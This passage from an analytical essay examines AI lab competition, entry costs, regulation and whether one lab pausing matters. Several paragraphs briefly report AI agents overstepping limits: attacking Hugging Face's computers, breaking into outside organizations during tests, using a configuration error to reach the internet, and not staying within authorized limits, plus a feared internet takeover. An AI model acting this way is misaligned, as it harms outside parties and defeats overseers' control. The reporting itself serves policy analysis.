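An entrant can also learn from a finished model through distillation, which means sending a powerful model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This saves much of the work of producing good training examples, but the entrant still needs a base model and computing power.

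Musk admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Semafor adds that many open Chinese models also learned from American ones. OpenAI has therefore contributed directly to some of its competitors, but we don't know how much worse those competitors would have been without its outputs.

A single safety-motivated lab can do little to stop developers from using model outputs to build competitors by refusing to sell access to its best model, as long as other models of similar quality are available. Refusing matters more if the lab leads by a wide margin. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. These bans have the same limit, and they work only if the company can detect the copying and punish it.

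### What entry costs

The labs' own estimates of what it takes to compete have risen enormously.

| Date | Estimate or commitment |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk wants OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google |
| July 2017 | Sutskever asks for 5,000 GPUs, at up to $12 million plus running costs, and thinks AGI may need less than $10 billion in hardware |
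| December 2018 | Musk says OpenAI needs billions of dollars a year |
| About the end of 2025 | OpenAI has infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion |

Sutskever explained in June 2017 why the cost had begun to rise. Until shortly before then, a large cluster could run more experiments than a small one, but no single experiment could use the whole cluster, so university labs could compete with Google. Once researchers learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, the smallest competitive cluster became 10 to 100 times larger.

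OpenAI and Anthropic have added to this cost by buying so much computing power. But Google and Facebook were already building large clusters before Anthropic existed, so safety-motivated labs can't have caused the whole rise.

Chipmakers and cloud companies gain from having more customers that compete with each other, so they may fund entrants that a leading lab's spending would otherwise deter. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, in return for help with Microsoft's cloud service. Amazon and Google later invested billions in Anthropic, and Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence.

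High spending discourages entry only if potential entrants expect it to reduce their own earnings. In Etro's models, a leader that invests early can keep others out because they know it will produce a lot. Investors in neolabs may not expect OpenAI's data centres to reduce their earnings. If they think the leaders' method will fail, they will see the spending as waste. If they hope to sell the start-up to a big company, competition for talent may even increase what they expect to earn.

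### Attempts to keep competitors out

Some of OpenAI's leaders wanted to discourage entry. On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email in the court record, quoted in Willison 2026).

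The plan relied on an open model deterring competitors, whereas open models are usually assumed to invite them. A free model helps people who want to build on it but hurts a start-up whose only product would be a model of the same quality. GPT-3 was already more than two years old, so OpenAI could have given away a similar model while selling better ones. OpenAI never properly tested the plan, because it didn't release an open-weight language model until 2025.

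The email is strong evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether the motive was safety or profit. A lab that feared a race and an ordinary company that wanted higher prices would both want fewer competitors. TechYes reproduces messages from the same period in which someone at OpenAI mentioned reducing competition as one consideration, but objected to rushing out a model merely because Stability was about to release one.

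OpenAI's leaders were also considering a ban on investors backing competing labs. Sutskever felt betrayed by Hoffman's decision to start Inflection, but Altman noted that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when no one else would. A ban on backing competitors would work best if few investors understood AI well enough to fund a lab. Many investors are now looking for new labs, so an entrant can more easily find another backer.

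Limiting access to a model may attract a competitor. *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Mirendil said it was building its own research tools because scientists have limited access to frontier ones. A company raising money has good reason to exaggerate how limited that access is. Still, if a safety-motivated lab restricts a useful capability because it is dangerous, another company can sell to the customers it turns away. The restriction would then only delay those customers until the competing product is ready.

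### Do safety rules shut out competitors?

Critics accuse safety-minded labs of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit themselves at the public's expense. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 and said the state laws it encouraged were hurting start-ups. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier claimed that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called that an "outrageous lie" in the interview covered by Fortune (2025).

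The charge is plausible in theory. A law that costs every developer the same amount burdens a large company less than a small one, and it works like a higher entry cost. An established lab might support such a law even if it did nothing for safety.

The details of the laws weaken the charge, however. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same two thresholds. Amodei cited California's revenue exemption in reply to Sacks and said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because many are its customers.

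That last argument applies only to start-ups that buy Claude. Anthropic could gain from helping those customers while restricting start-ups that train rival models. The revenue threshold is the better reply because it covers both groups. A neolab with no product has no revenue, so it is exempt from the heaviest duties however much it spends on training.

This makes the choice of threshold important. An earlier version of New York's bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Safe Superintelligence, with $8 billion, could easily have crossed that threshold, but with no product it can stay below a revenue threshold for years. The final version, which uses revenue, therefore does less to deter entry but leaves some well-funded labs with lighter duties.

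Laws that require developers to publish safety plans probably keep out very few frontier developers. A successful entrant will eventually have to comply, so forward-looking investors might expect slightly lower profits. But the cost of publishing a plan is tiny for a company with $500 million in revenue, and even less significant for one that needs a billion dollars to train its models.

Export controls are a more serious restriction. Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reports that Amodei called for limits on selling advanced chips to China and drew a public rebuke from Nvidia's Huang. Such limits are meant to hold back Chinese developers, who are also Anthropic's competitors. Amodei could sincerely believe that the limits protect national security and still benefit from them. Huang also has an interest in the matter, because the limits reduce Nvidia's sales.

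The 2015 emails offer some evidence about motive from before these companies had a market to protect. Altman promised that the new lab would aggressively support all regulation, and he suggested delaying a public letter on the subject until the lab was under way. His suggestion shows some concern for tactics, but nobody could have expected regulation to protect sales that OpenAI didn't yet have.

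### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic's defenders start from the premise in Altman's first email, that someone will build advanced AI anyway, and conclude that it is better to have careful people among the leaders than to leave the field to companies that care less. Amodei also argues that if most of the industry adopts good standards, the remaining companies will have to follow. This argument can hold even if Anthropic doesn't reduce the number of competitors, but only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would have taken its place and influences others more through its standards than through its competition.

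Critics reply that acting on the premise has helped make it true. People who worried about AI helped start DeepMind, others founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind's owner from winning, and a group from OpenAI founded Anthropic. Each group could claim that the race was already under way, but each also added to it. Some critics point out that Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and so helped start the race that Anthropic then joined. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argues that competition between developers makes it harder to put safety first.

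The best evidence that Anthropic hurried a competitor concerns ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release a chatbot within weeks after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing one. If that is right, Anthropic's existence brought forward the release of the product that set off the AI boom. But Forbes gave the success of image generators as a reason for the same decision, and in an October 2022 email Altman named Stability, not Anthropic, as the company to beat. OpenAI may well have been worried about both companies.

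The wider effect depends on how much of Anthropic's work other labs would have done without it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic does a fifth of all frontier research and that progress is proportional to the total amount of research.

| If Anthropic had never existed | Total research compared with now | Time needed for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Others would have done all of its work | 100% | 12.0 months |
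| Others would have done three quarters | 95% | 12.6 months |
| Others would have done half | 90% | 13.3 months |
| Others would have done none | 80% | 15.0 months |
| Others would have done none, and labs that Anthropic drew in (a tenth of the total) would be missing too | 70% | 17.1 months |

The first row is the neutrality result, and the last is roughly what the harshest critics believe. Nobody can observe which row is right, so even people who know the companies well have to guess.

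If Anthropic had not been founded, its founders would probably have kept working on AI at OpenAI, Google or another start-up, so they would have done much of its early research elsewhere. Its investors' choices are harder to predict. Google already had its own labs and might have given them the money. Amazon had no leading model in 2023 and might have backed a different start-up, perhaps one with less interest in safety, or spent more on its own research. If Amazon had stayed out of frontier AI, some of the computing power that Anthropic now uses might have gone to ordinary cloud customers.

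## What other developers did when a lab held back, 2022 to 2026

Nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone without Anthropic, but AI labs have sometimes withheld a finished model or paused training. The neutrality result implies that when a cautious lab does less in this way, other developers will do enough more to make up for it.

Launch dates alone aren't enough to test that prediction. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so a competitor that launches one a week after a pause begins must have planned the launch before the pause. Better evidence would be a change in the competitor's plans after it learned of the pause, such as an earlier launch date or a larger order for chips, but outsiders seldom see those plans.

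### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NDTV quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company held the model back for fear that releasing it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. *What is Anthropic’s Claude and what is it capable of?* reports that Anthropic considered a release in spring 2022 but waited until March 2023. Amodei calls the decision "very commercially expensive" in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

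OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than halfway through Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's leaders reportedly hurried because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, they were reacting to a launch they expected rather than filling a gap that Anthropic had left in the market. A lab that holds back can't ease the pressure on a competitor that doesn't know about the delay or doesn't expect it to last.

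Holding Claude back may still have delayed the AI boom by seven or eight months, if a spring 2022 release would have been received the way ChatGPT later was. The delay could hardly have been much longer because, as Amodei recalls, "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" too. Once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude back could no longer prevent a race, and Anthropic released it within four months.

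### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

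Anthropic's reason was close to the neutrality result. It argued that the danger depends on all developers, so if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

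Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. It doesn't promise to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind.

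These terms follow the logic of neutrality fairly closely. A lab with a long lead can stop temporarily without anyone taking its place, and a lab whose competitors are all careful can't use them to justify its own haste. But the terms are hard to apply because developers keep unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times but kept the appendix on competitors.

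The change shows how Anthropic expects its competitors to behave, but it isn't evidence of how they would. It also shows that a lab can drop a pledge it no longer wants to keep. A competitor that trusted the original pledge might have planned to take advantage of a pause, but a well-informed one would have known that Anthropic could rewrite its own policy.

### Models held back by government order

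The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic complied by suspending the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks.

Anthropic didn't choose the timing, so the suspension could have been a fairly clean test of what competitors do when a leading lab suddenly withdraws its best models. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had GPT-5.6 nearly ready, but officials decided it had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers.

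The episode therefore provides little evidence about what happens when one lab pauses alone. But it shows how a rule can work where one lab's restraint might not, because the government applied similar limits to the company best placed to fill the gap.

### Pauses that the labs chose

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks the part that prepares models for release, and had postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

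Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Neither company stopped launching products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026), and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. Labs can sell models they have already trained while they pause training later ones, so customers may not notice a short pause.

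OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training all of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

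Two competitors launched models during those 11 days, Anthropic on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Google on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Anthropic could not have trained a model in the two days after OpenAI stopped, and Google could hardly have done so in ten. Both companies simply carried on, which is enough to put the lab that pauses at a disadvantage but isn't evidence that competitors speed up in response.

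OpenAI also held back a model it had already trained. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. When training resumed, it was still unclear how long the model would be held back. Customers waiting for it could buy Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic may have gained sales without changing its plans.

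At least one competitor also held back that summer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta may have been reacting to the same kinds of danger as OpenAI and Anthropic rather than to their pauses. Either way, one lab's pause is less likely to help its competitors when they have their own reasons to stop.

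### "If we stop, others will not"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that help develop their successors, sets out the case against one lab pausing alone. The lab could pause immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that Anthropic wants. If the least cautious developers caught up during the pause, everyone might be less safe.

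In terms of the earlier models, the claim is that the total stays the same while its composition gets worse. The total stays the same only if other developers can do the same work at about the same time and have the chips and staff for it. They also must not rely on the paused lab for published methods or model outputs to train on, or stop for the same reasons. Whether a pause does harm then depends on whether the developers who take over are less careful.

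All the competitors in the cases above were established companies. Under free entry, neutrality depends on newcomers, who would have to raise billions of dollars and find a team. An 11-day pause is too short for that and gives them no reason to try. A capability that a lab withholds for years might give them both the time and a reason, and Mirendil cited scientists' limited access to frontier tools as a reason for building its own.

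For a pause of weeks or months, the models with a fixed number of rivals are therefore a better guide, and in them rivals replace only part of the lost output. If the public firm in the numerical market cuts its output by one unit, a single private rival makes a third of a unit more. Two rivals together replace half a unit, and six replace three quarters. Rivals with no spare capacity would replace less, and AI developers that are short of chips may be in that position. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expects other developers to have trouble catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, each of these two has only one close rival.

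Research differs from output because a lab that is behind can pause without delaying the most advanced model. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of the next one and both normally progress at the same speed.

| What happens | Delay to the most advanced model | Leading lab's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses for 1 month | 1 month | 2 months ahead |
| It pauses for 3 months | 3 months | Level |
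| It pauses for 6 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| Both labs pause for 6 months | 6 months | 3 months ahead |

A leader acting alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. If Anthropic kept its promise to delay while it has a significant lead, it would use up some of that lead but stay in first place. The delay would be longer than the table shows if the follower had been learning from the leader's models, and shorter if the leader's customers moved to the follower and their spending funded more of its research.

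A lab that withholds a finished model from customers may not slow research, because the model may still help the lab build the next one. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026.

### What else a pause can change

Competitors sometimes copy a lab's caution instead of exploiting it, although the argument for carrying on treats their behaviour as given. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators check its safety practices, with much the same access as employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

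This is the clearest case in these years of one lab responding to another's unilateral step, which it matched. It is weaker evidence about pauses, because letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than losing months of research. Altman had also been discussing the pace of AI within OpenAI for weeks, so he may have been ready to agree.

A cautious lab can also influence the law. GovAI reports that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Labs adopted these frameworks voluntarily before governments made similar duties law. A leading lab that sacrificed a lot by stopping might likewise convince officials that the danger is serious, but Anthropic doubts that stopping alone would do much for public deliberation. OpenAI's pauses don't show which view is right, because they were short and OpenAI presented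 the September one as time to repair its security, not as an appeal to governments.

Who leads may matter even if the pace stays the same. In the earlier illustration of a research race, replacing the careful lab with less careful firms would raise the risk of disaster from 15 percent to 20 percent, although the discovery would come no sooner. This is a reason for a careful lab to stay in the race. But every lab can believe that it is the careful one, and staying reduces the risk only if the lab really is more careful than the firms that would replace it. Outside evaluators could provide some evidence of whether it is.

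### Why the calls are for joint action

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

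The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. Reece (2026) quotes their explanation that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their argument is that no company or country can slow things down alone.

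Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Promises alone don't solve the problem, because each player still gains by breaking them. The players need some way to check on each other or to penalize cheating.

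In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed that large groups of agents could do things nobody had asked of them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet.

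His plan begins with the outside evaluators, whom a lab can admit without waiting for anyone else. They would also make later agreements easier to check. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He proposes to give companies enough time to make each model safe, without halting training.

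Agreements between companies to hold back raise a legal problem, because antitrust authorities normally suspect a cartel when competitors jointly restrict output. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause would raise the most serious antitrust concerns. For this reason, Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support.

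Free entry is a further difficulty that official permission wouldn't remove. In Erkal and Piccinin's research race, outside firms replaced whatever effort the cooperating firms withdrew. An agreement among the American leaders could likewise slow the frontier only until an outside developer caught up. The delay could be much longer than one lab could achieve alone, because the nearest outsider would be further behind. But to last, the agreement would have to include Chinese developers and any newcomer able to reach the frontier.

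In its June essay, Anthropic said a joint pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

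### Those who reject a slowdown

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. Musk had reservations, because he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models.

The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were hostile to a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each side treated a slowdown as a gain for the other, which makes an agreement harder to reach but doesn't show that either would be worse off if both slowed down.

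Other critics question Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares days before its June essay. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* repeats the charge of regulatory capture. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic was a front-runner in the race when it called for a slowdown.

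The suspicion is reasonable, because if all developers slow down together, the leader keeps its lead (last row of the table above), and it may earn more if the rules also keep newcomers out. But a joint slowdown could still reduce the danger even if it served Anthropic's interests.

Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's essay was mainly marketing. He also objected that tracking scattered computers and research around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities, and that without strict verification, competing countries might ignore a pause and take the lead. This is the claim that others will continue, applied to countries instead of companies. Anthropic largely agrees that verification is difficult, because a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo. It adds that governments took decades to build the inspections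 and trust behind earlier arms treaties. Anthropic has promised research on verification but expects to have much less time than those governments had.
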